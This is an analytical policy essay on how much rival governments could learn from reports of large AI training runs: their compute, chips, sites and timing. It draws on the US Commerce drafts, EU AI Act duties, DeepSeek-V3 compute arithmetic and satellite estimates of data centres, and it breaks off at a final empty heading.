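# What Reports on AI Training Runs Would Reveal to Rival Governments

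## What a training-run report contains and how a rival could read it

A training run is a computation in which specialized chips adjust an AI model's numerical parameters (its weights) until the model predicts its training data well. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The biggest runs of recent years took more than 10^25 FLOP.

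Only a few companies, known as frontier labs, train at that scale. They develop the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Some own their chips, and others rent them from a compute provider, a company such as Microsoft or Amazon that operates data centers for itself and for customers.

Computation is easier to count than most things about AI because chips are physical, expensive and use a lot of electricity. Governments have therefore looked to training compute as a trigger for oversight. A training-run report is a record, given to an authority by a lab or compute provider, of who carried out a large run, where, when and with how much computation. Governments want these records for domestic purposes such as safety testing and defense planning. Some researchers would also have rival states share them,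 so that each could check whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit. But a record good enough to prove restraint may also show the rival how far ahead or behind it is. The seriousness of this risk depends on what the record contains and how much the rival had already worked out.

### The American drafts

The most detailed American design for reporting by frontier labs dates from September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, as well as any computing cluster with both a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines. A cluster of that speed needs around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the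 16-bit precision common in training. At its theoretical peak, it would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, though real runs achieve only part of the peak. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

Companies would report in two steps. Each quarter, a company would email BIS a notice of any such run or cluster, including any planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer each request for clarification. A company that had filed a notice but had nothing further to report would have to confirm this each quarter for seven consecutive quarters.

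A rival who saw only the notices would learn that a lab had used more than 10^26 operations in a training run, or planned to within six months, but little about how far it had exceeded that threshold. In 2024 even this would have been informative, because BIS estimated that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Outside estimates put several 2025 models above it, so an informed reader would now learn very little from the same notice about a leading lab.

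The answers are another matter. BIS fixed four topics for its questions:

- training activities under way or planned, and the physical and digital protections around them
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they guard them
- the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities
- anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security

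Because of that last topic, nobody can put an upper limit on what a company's file would have contained. The executive order behind the draft also required owners of computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

The security answers in these files look more damaging than the size of the training runs, which gets most of the discussion. A document that explains where a lab keeps its weights, who has them and how they are protected would help a rival steal them. The rival would then have the model itself, which is worth far more than an estimate of the compute used to train it. Red-team results would show whether an unreleased model can find software vulnerabilities or help someone make a biological weapon. A foreign government doesn't need the security answers or the red-team results to check a limit on training compute, so negotiators could leave both out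 of an exchange. But a hacker who got into the domestic database would still find them.

Some of BIS's definitions affect how the numbers should be read. BIS followed industry convention in counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so an analyst who counted them as one would be off by a factor of two. It also defined training to include both the initial pass over the data and the later stages in which developers shape a model's behavior, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

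As far as the public record shows, the draft has not become law. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, lists it as proposed, not enacted. That entry relies on a copy of the text from November 2024, so it is weak evidence of the draft's current status, but no final version appears to have followed. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's commentary, refers to it as repealed. The Defense Production Act, under which BIS meant to collect the information, remains in force, and a later president could use it again.

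The Commerce Department had already collected records of roughly this kind through BIS before the repeal, whatever happened to the quarterly schedule. In January 2024, before drafting the rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Federal Register notice describes the replies as information responsive to the order's requirements.

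The department's other draft, also from January 2024, concerned foreign customers of US cloud services. A US compute provider would have had to file a report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would report to the provider, which would pass the report on. The department left the technical threshold to later guidance, but it was very specific about the contents. On the customer, it wanted:

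- the name, address and ultimate beneficial owner
- the place from which the training request came
- the means of payment, down to credit card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets
- email, telephone and the internet addresses from which the customer had logged in, with the date and time of each access

A report on a training run was to include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, the type of AI chip, the customer's policies for protecting model weights, and any theft of weights or code in the previous four years.

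This report is much more detailed than the quarterly notice, and its subjects are foreign rather than American. A Chinese lab that rented chips in Virginia would appear in it, but OpenAI, training a model for itself in Texas, would not. The rival government reading the reports would therefore be the American one. US companies would appear only in limited cases, such as when one trained a model for a foreign client or invested in a foreign developer partly through computing credits.

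AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists this draft, too, as not enacted, in a copy from March 2025. The draft's duty to identify customers comes from an earlier order on malicious cyber activity. BIS explained when it released the draft that the Commerce Department had already consulted on that order in 2021. The duty to report training came from the 2023 order that Trump revoked.

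The department has since addressed the same concern through export licenses. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely in third countries, and the rule has been in force since November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This measure is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic, and 12 million units equals roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of the cluster BIS had in mind in 2024.

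According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers must be able to produce information on a foreign data center's customers and their owners. A supplier that relies on the exception for recommendation systems must tell BIS who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. These records would show who has access to how much computing power but not what anyone trained with it, so they only loosely resemble a training-run report.

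### The European duty

The reporting duty that binds American labs today comes from the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to have "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. Labs reserve their chips well in advance, so they may learn this, and have to report it, before training ends. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, to any company that places such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

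The notification can be brief, since the provider only has to supply information showing that the model meets the condition. The Act also requires providers to keep more detailed technical documentation, which the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, can ask to see. It covers the model's architecture, its number of parameters, the computation and time that training took, and the energy used. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so a model's inclusion in that category is not meant to stay secret.

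American labs therefore already owe a foreign authority information that their own government does not routinely collect under either Commerce draft. The EU is an ally and a large market, and its officials have a duty of confidentiality, so a lab willing to file in Brussels may not be willing to file in Beijing. But the arrangement undercuts the idea that such figures can never leave American hands, and the US government has no control over how well the EU protects them.

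The fields in these three designs differ a good deal in what they offer a rival.

| Field | Where it appears | What a rival could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations in a run | January 2024 draft; EU documentation | The scale of the model and, roughly, the money behind it |
| Dates or duration | Both US drafts (planned dates); EU documentation (training time) | When a new model might arrive |
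| Type of chip | January 2024 draft | How modern the hardware is, and whether export controls bite |
| Location and speed of clusters | September 2024 draft | Capacity for future runs; a site to watch or attack |
| Customer, payment and login records | January 2024 draft | Who rents computing power from whom |
| Protection of weights | Both US drafts | Where a theft might succeed |
| Red-team results | September 2024 draft | What an unreleased model can do |
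| Architecture and parameter count | EU documentation | Clues to the lab's methods |

### Owning chips and using them

The September 2024 draft combined declarations of ownership and use, which are worth keeping apart. A company that reports a cluster declares what chips it has and where they are, while one that reports a training run declares what it did with its chips.

An agreement between states would probably need both training-run reports and a list of chips and sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed, divides the job of checking an AI agreement into two parts. Inspectors have to establish that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second part means accounting for the activity of every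 known data center and making sure that nobody has a hidden one. A list of chips and sites is the starting point for the search for hidden capacity, but it cannot show how the chips were used.

Declarations of how chips are used are probably more sensitive than declarations of chips and sites. Baker and colleagues want to protect information, "especially models, data, and code", that a list of chips and sites does not contain, and they would prefer labs to declare their uses through technology that keeps the contents confidential. A large data center is hard to hide from satellites, and its owner has often already announced it to investors. The code for a training run takes years to develop, and a competitor who obtains it can use it within a week.

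That concern for confidentiality, though, applies to a particular kind of use declaration. Baker and colleagues want a system that could check many different rules, such as a rule that a lab must test a model for its usefulness to weapons builders before releasing it widely. To run such a test, an inspector has to know which model, data and code the lab actually used. A declaration with that much detail is thick. A thin one might report only that a particular data center performed 3 × 10^26 operations on training between March and June. It contains no weights or code, but it would be enough, at least on paper, to check a cap on training compute. Concerns about thick declarations don't apply unchanged to thin ones, and the American drafts are mostly thin. Neither would have required a lab to hand over its code or weights.

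However, a declaration with few details is only a claim, and checking it may require much more detailed evidence. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, trusted chips repeat parts of the declared computation, which requires the code and the data. Another method measures the power that a data center draws and compares it with the declared total. The sensitivity of a one-line total therefore depends partly on whether anyone can check it without seeing the details of the run, and the confidential techniques for doing so are still immature.

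### Three routes to a rival

A report written for one government can reach another in three ways, and they deliver different things.

Two governments might agree to exchange reports limited to the same negotiated fields, an arrangement known as symmetric disclosure. American law leaves some room for this. The Defense Production Act lets officials disclose what companies submit under it only if the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense.

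Alternatively, both governments might file their reports with an international body, as most states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The rival would then learn whatever the body passes on, plus whatever its nationals on the staff tell it.

A rival could also steal the reports from a domestic database. It would then have the whole file, including the answers about security and red-teaming that no negotiator would trade, and the victim might not find out. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, but the same document told companies to send their notices by email.

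Unlike the other two routes, theft requires no agreement and is possible as soon as a government starts collecting reports. This complicates the usual objection to international exchange, because what a rival would learn through an agreement should be compared with what it could already steal. If Beijing has a good chance of reading the Commerce Department's files, the United States gives up little by negotiating an exchange of totals with little detail. It gives up more if the files are secure or if it keeps none.

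How far a rival trusts a report also depends on how it got the report. The rival knows that a figure another government hands over may be false. A lab's confidential answer to its own regulator is easier to believe, because the lab gave it under legal penalty and never meant a foreign government to see it. A stolen report is therefore probably more useful to a rival than an exchanged one with the same contents.

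### Added intelligence value

Added intelligence value is the difference a report makes to a rival's estimates and decisions, beyond what the rival already knows from other sources. It is a better measure of how much a report gives away than secrecy is, because labs and officials keep many things confidential that a competent foreign analyst has already worked out.

Suppose that analysts in Beijing, using chip sales, satellite photographs and electricity figures, believe that an American lab's latest run took between 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP. They spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so they think the total is as likely to fall between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 as between 4 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26. If the lab's report states only that the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, they learn nothing from it, however tightly the lab guarded it. If the report gives a total of 5 × 10^26 and they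 believe it, their range shrinks from a factor of four to a single number.

The value of the sharper number depends on what they would do with it. Suppose the Chinese government would want to launch an emergency construction program if the American run had exceeded 6 × 10^26, and not otherwise. On the analysts' existing estimate, the chance that it did is about one in five. Suppose also that the program costs 10 units and that failing to launch it when needed does 30 units of harm.

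Without the report, the government does best to wait, because its expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 if it waits and a certain 10 if it builds. With a truthful total, it builds only when it has to, and its expected loss falls to 0.2 × 10 = 2. The report's expected value to Beijing is therefore 4 units, even though there is an 80% chance it will only confirm that waiting was right. If the government's trigger were raised to 10^27, outside the analysts' range, the report would have no value for this decision, although it would improve the estimate just as much.

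The same record can therefore be worth a lot to one reader and nothing to another. A state with good satellites and well-placed sources gains less from it than a state without them. A lab that has already published its training compute reveals nothing more by filing the figure with a regulator. If the analysts suspect that the lab has inflated its total, they will move their estimate only part of the way toward it, so the report is worth less than 4 units.

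## What reports reveal about the scale of training

The analysts in that example received a total in FLOP, but not every report would include one. A lab knows how large its model is and how much text it trained on, so it can count the operations directly. A compute provider knows which chips a customer rented and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing records and basic technical data probably let a provider work out how much compute a customer has used, and whether the work was large-scale training, without access to the customer's code or data. A rival could estimate training compute from either the lab's records or the provider's, but the estimate from the provider's records would be less accurate.

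### Two ways to count

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that collects data on AI models and chips, describes both approaches. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The other approach starts from the model:

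training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, a model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network.

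Epoch AI says in *Estimation*, the methods page for its model database, that it prefers to count a training run's operations from the model when it can, because the hardware formula usually requires guessing utilization.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, is small by the standards of today's frontier, but DeepSeek published enough about it to use both formulas. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training (the main pass over the data) covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

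An H800 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At full speed throughout, the chips would have performed:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The model formula gives a much lower figure:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the second result by the first gives a utilization of about 35%. An analyst who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times the correct figure, so a reported parameter count can mislead a reader who doesn't know which count it is.

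The 35% is measured against the H800's 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the chip is theoretically twice as fast. Against the 8-bit peak, utilization was only about 17%. Neither peak is quite right, because DeepSeek kept some sensitive steps in 16 or 32 bits, but analysts have to choose one, and the wrong choice can double their estimate.

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's engineers include the operations used for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. The simple formula leaves these out. A token only needs to be compared with those before it, so half of the full table of comparisons is unnecessary, and engineers disagree about whether to count that half.

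| Way of counting DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | FLOP | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% |
| With attention, necessary half only | 3.7 × 10^24 | 39% |
| With attention, full table | 4.1 × 10^24 | 44% |

All three rows describe the same run on the same chips, yet the highest figure is about 25% above the lowest. If two governments exchanged totals without agreeing on how to calculate them, each could be honest and still suspect the other of falsifying its figures.

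The model formula otherwise gives results close to developers' own figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied its own version to DeepSeek's published design and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all stages of training. For a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the simple formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the developers' report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates 6.74 × 10^24. These checks test the arithmetic but not the developers' honesty. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, but outsiders have to take the number of tokens largely on trust.

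### Chip-hours alone

Suppose a rival had only a provider's record of 2.664 million H800 hours. If it assumed a utilization of between 25% and 45%, it would conclude that the run took between 2.4 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ends of that range differ by less than a factor of two, and the total from the model formula is near the middle. For most purposes, this estimate is almost as good as having the total. Even the most reliable grade in Epoch AI's database allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction.

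The assumption about utilization rests on little evidence, though. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs, but it had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it studied the growth of training compute. Some smaller developers report figures well outside that range. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of around 21% in pre-training and 8% in a later stage. In *Thomson* (2026), the utilization figures for each stage give a compute estimate 2.2 times as high as a flat 30% would, mainly because one stage reached 85%. That figure is so high that the developers may have measured how busy the chips were rather than how much useful arithmetic they did. Both runs used less than a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so they are weak evidence about frontier labs, which have stronger reasons to keep expensive chips working.

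The choice of precision is probably a bigger danger. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for studying data centers says that, to the institute's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. An analyst who therefore applied 25 to 45% to the H800's 8-bit peak would estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took between 4.7 × 10^24 and 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. All three totals in the table above fall outside that range.

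Rented hours also differ from training hours. The main run for the Swiss model took around 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. *Apertus* estimates that a realistic schedule would need 4,096 chips for about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours. A rival who counted every hour on a provider's bill as training would overestimate the run by nearly half.

Both formulas also work less well for labs that spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to generating text rather than adjusting weights, so multiplying parameters and training tokens by six doesn't capture it. DeepSeek-V3's training took only 5,000 chip-hours after pre-training and context extension, under 0.2% of the total. In the *Thomson* project, by contrast, continued pre-training and one stage of reinforcement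 learning together took 85% of the compute.

### From scale to capability and spending

The most obvious use of a compute figure is to forecast how capable a lab's next model will be. Within one family of models, benchmark scores rise fairly predictably with training compute. Forecasts are less accurate across labs, because some labs get more capability out of the same compute. An American analyst who knew only DeepSeek-V3's training compute in 2024 would probably have underrated the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* claims performance comparable to leading closed models of the time, including GPT-4o, from a run that used about a third as much compute as the EU's threshold.

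Once a model is released, analysts can also estimate its training compute from its performance. Epoch AI does this for some secretive labs' models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. The method is rough, but a rival can use it without anyone's permission, so a rival learns more from a compute report while the model is still unreleased.

A lab's spending is hard to judge from a single training run. DeepSeek estimated that V3's training cost $5.6 million, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* puts the cost at $2.9 million, using a similar number of hours and a lower rental price. Both figures leave out earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of acquiring the chips. At the rates that Epoch AI uses for data centers, a cluster of 2,048 chips that draw as much power as H100s needs about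 3 megawatts and costs around $110 million to build, roughly twenty times DeepSeek's estimate for the run. A rival would therefore need information about the cluster to judge whether a lab can afford to keep going.

### Checking declared training against chip supply

A rival could also compare the training that a country declares with the chips it is known to have. This would be most useful to Washington, because smugglers have been evading its restrictions on chip sales to China on a large but unknown scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses chips' speed as a number of H100s, were smuggled through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

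The range is so wide mainly because most smuggling may go undetected. Epoch AI had to assume that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, but they don't establish how many chips were involved. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

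*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) suggests using customs data to look for chip imports that exceed what a country's declared facilities need. With reports on training, a rival government could also check whether a country had declared more training than its known chips could do. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired around 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. An H100 that trains all year at 35% utilization performs about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, so those chips could do at most about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If Chinese labs together declared 2 × 10^28 FLOP for one year, they would need about 600,000 more H100-equivalents from other sources.

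In practice, the gap would rarely be so clear. Labs use many of their chips to serve customers and to run experiments too small to report, so declared training should be far below the ceiling even if a third of the chips are smuggled. A report on a single run would not show such a gap, since DeepSeek-V3 used less than 0.2% of that legal stock. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, generally legally, so an analyst would have to know where each run took place before drawing conclusions.

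The type of chip is more likely to reveal smuggling. Epoch AI thinks that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 models, which US rules barred from China. A company that reported using B200s in a Chinese data center would in effect be admitting that the chips were smuggled.

Leaving the chip type out of a report might do little to hide it. If the report gives both total operations and chip-hours, a reader can divide one by the other to get the average speed of each chip. For DeepSeek-V3, the result is 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is above the theoretical 16-bit peak of an A100, the generation before the H800. A B200 at 35% utilization would average 7.9 × 10^14. An H100 would need 80% utilization to match that at 16-bit precision, which is very unlikely in a large run. Heavy use of 8-bit arithmetic could make the comparison less reliable, but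 negotiators who want to hide the chip type should still avoid exchanging both numbers.

An American analyst could use other evidence to interpret a report of a very large Chinese run. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A very large run could therefore suggest that the developer used Western chips, possibly smuggled ones. Chinese officials can make the same inference, and would have a reason to understate any run that used smuggled chips. They would learn less from reports on American runs, because American labs buy their chips openly and often boast about how many they have.

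### What outsiders can already estimate

Analysts without access to government files already know a good deal about the hardware. A large AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually sits outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to calculate the power available to the computers. It then infers the likely type of chip from the owner's recent purchases, and divides the available power by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server to estimate the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

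Where reference values are available, the institute's power estimates fall between 77% and 118% of them, and it expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so the error at a new site may be larger. Its analysts once mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for another type and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't fit standard Amazon data centers, which have no obvious fans outside.

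Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem than inaccuracy. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database included 45% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where companies have to file for permits and local governments often put the documents online. Analysts can also study Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which it ranks as the largest data center in the world.

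Electricity use and capital spending are cruder checks. Wasil and colleagues think analysts could estimate the number of operations from a data center's energy use, but that the estimate might only be good enough to catch large violations of a limit. Epoch AI assumes a gigawatt of computing power costs about $38 billion to build. An analyst can use that figure to roughly estimate capacity from a company's announced investment, although prices vary a lot with hardware and location.

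None of these methods shows what the chips are doing. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, since labs often rent capacity under secret deals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis of Chinese chip supply, says the US government also can't know how China uses its compute without information on customers.

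A single site illustrates how much this gap matters. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and lists Google DeepMind as its user, but marks that as speculative. If Google devoted the whole site to one training run for 90 days at 35% utilization, the run would reach about 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision. If Google used a quarter of the site for 30 days, the total would be a twelfth of that. A training-run report would remove this twelvefold uncertainty, which is much larger than the effect of a 1.4-fold error in the number of chips.

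Developers sometimes publish the amount of compute they used for training, as DeepSeek did in its paper on V3, but closed labs generally do not. Epoch AI classes its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as "speculative", meaning that the true figure could be 31 times higher or lower. There appear to be no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. A report on one of these models would add a great deal to what the public knows and less to what a well-informed government knows, though how much less is unknown.

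### An exact figure, a band or a notice

Governments could agree to report a band, such as 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, instead of the exact total, or to give notice only when a run passes a threshold. To compare these options, suppose analysts believe that a closed lab's latest run used between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly a factor of ten either side of their best guess. Suppose also that the true figure is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that they trust the report.

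| What the report gives | Highest remaining value divided by lowest | Share of the original range removed (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the run exceeded 10^26 | 30 | 26% |
| Band of 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 | 3.3 | 74% |
| Chip type and chip-hours, with utilization of 25 to 45% | 1.8 | 87% |
| Total operations, counting convention unknown | 1.25 | 95% |

The analysts learn almost nothing from the notice, but the band gives them most of the information an exact figure would. However, if the lab had to report any run above 10^26 and filed no notice, the analysts would conclude that its run was below that threshold, which would narrow their range as much as the band does. A notice requirement therefore reveals the most about labs that have fallen behind.

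The position of a band's edges can matter more than its width. In the earlier example, the analysts in Beijing started with a range of 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and their government's trigger for a construction program was 6 × 10^26. An exact total was worth about 4 units to them.

If a report put the run in the band from 3 × 10^26 to 10^27, the chance that the program was needed would rise from about 21% to 29%. The expected loss from waiting would then be 8.8 units, less than the program's cost of 10 units, so Beijing would still wait. It would also wait if the report put the run in the band below. The bands would narrow Beijing's estimate, but they are worth nothing to it in this case because neither result would change its decision.

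If the band edge moved from 3 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, a run in the upper band would have a 61% chance of exceeding the trigger. The government would then build, and the report would be worth nearly 3 units, about 70% of the value of the exact figure. Negotiators who wanted to reveal as little as possible would have to keep the edges of their bands away from the other side's trigger, which the other side has no reason to disclose.

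## What reports reveal about timing

A compute total gives the size of a run but not when it happened. The January 2024 American draft on foreign cloud customers called for each run's expected start and completion dates. The September 2024 draft covered American labs' runs during the quarter and those planned for the next six months. Its text in the Federal Register has no set field for a run's start date, length or interruptions, although BIS could have asked about all three in follow-up questions. A compute provider would already have many of these dates because it charges customers by the hour.

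### Start, duration and completion

A planned start date shows only that a lab intends to train a large model. It becomes more useful once the run begins, because comparing it with the actual date shows how late the run started. A rival government that had seen several of a lab's runs start late would know how much delay to expect in the next one.

If the rival also knows the size of the cluster and the number of chip-hours planned, it can divide the chip-hours by the number of chips to work out roughly when the run will end. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 1,300 hours (54 days). This calculation leaves no time for problems. For the Swiss model Apertus, the same division gives 61 days, a month less than its developers thought realistic.

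Duration also helps a rival estimate the scale of a training run, so omitting total operations from a report conceals less than it appears to if the report gives the site and the duration.

Even without a completion date, a rival can put a rough limit on how long a run will last. Epoch AI, which has training times for 38 models released after 2020, estimates the longest worthwhile run from its opportunity cost. A lab that starts today commits itself to today's chips and methods, while a lab that waits can use better ones. Suppose that waiting makes each day of training more productive at a steady exponential rate of g per year. For a run that has to end on a fixed date, the lab gets the most out of it when:

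duration in years = 1 / g

If a day of training became three times as productive each year, the growth rate g would be about 1.1 and the best duration for a run would be about 11 months. A lab that started earlier and finished on the same date would end up with a worse model. The tripling is only an illustration, but the same reasoning is why a rival who knows that a run has started can expect it to end within a year or so.

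### Interruptions and stages of training

Interruptions are harder to interpret, because a provider's log would give the times of the stops but not the reasons. Suppose a log shows one run that stopped after nine days, another after twelve, and a third that lasted two months. These could be two failures and a success, or two planned experiments followed by the main run. A stop might also be a pause, because labs save copies of a model as they train it and can resume after a hardware fault without starting again.

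A rival can spot failures more easily when it can compare plans with results. If a lab announced in April that it would carry out a run above the threshold by October, and no such run appears in its later reports, the lab must have delayed the run, canceled it or stopped it early. In each case, its next model will probably be late.

A report could also give separate dates for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Pre-training comes first, so a long reinforcement learning run suggests that the lab already has a base model and may be close to a release. But labs can repeat reinforcement learning on the same model many times. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra, its flagship model, while it prepared Astra for release. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and announced four days later that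 Astra would be available soon. A rival who saw only the restart could have concluded that OpenAI's next release was months away.

### From the end of training to release

The best-known interval between training and release is GPT-4's. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release in March 2023. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model. OpenAI had therefore already trained GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT with an older model in November 2022, and a foreign analyst who judged the company by its products would have underestimated it.

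Comparable figures for 2025 and 2026 are scarce because closed labs rarely announce when they finish training. Only a minimum is known for Astra. OpenAI must have had a working version by August 7, when it determined that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it still hadn't released the model on September 1. The interval was therefore at least 25 days, some of which OpenAI spent on extra safeguards. It could be much longer, so Astra doesn't show whether six months is still typical.

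A completion date is of limited use in forecasting a model's release because the time between the two is uncertain. If a rival knew that training had ended on March 1, and thought the lab would take between one and six months to release the model, it would expect the release between April 1 and September 1. Its estimate would be nearly the same if it knew only that training had ended around the start of March.

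Some models may never reach the public. *AI Researchers' Views* reports that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while only 20% expected a public release. One participant predicted that labs would train a large model, keep it, and use it to teach the cheaper models they sell. A record of the large training run might then be the only evidence outside the lab that the model existed.

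Knowing that a training run is complete doesn't reveal how the lab uses the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates unreleased models from "internally deployed" ones, which a lab uses for privileged tasks such as AI research, whether or not they are also public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this internal use affects how quickly later public models arrive. A rival government would therefore want to know about it, but would need information on what the chips did after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes policymakers' knowledge of internally deployed systems as particularly limited, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public usually learns what a model can do around the time of its release.

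Completion dates would also correct a common measure of the race between the two countries. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If both sides' labs hold finished models back, the real gap is:

gap between finished models = gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

If American labs released models six months after finishing them and Chinese labs released theirs after one month, a seven-month gap between releases would mean a 12-month gap between finished models. The Chinese government can ask its own labs about their delays, so it lacks only the American dates.

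### Why plans are worth more than records

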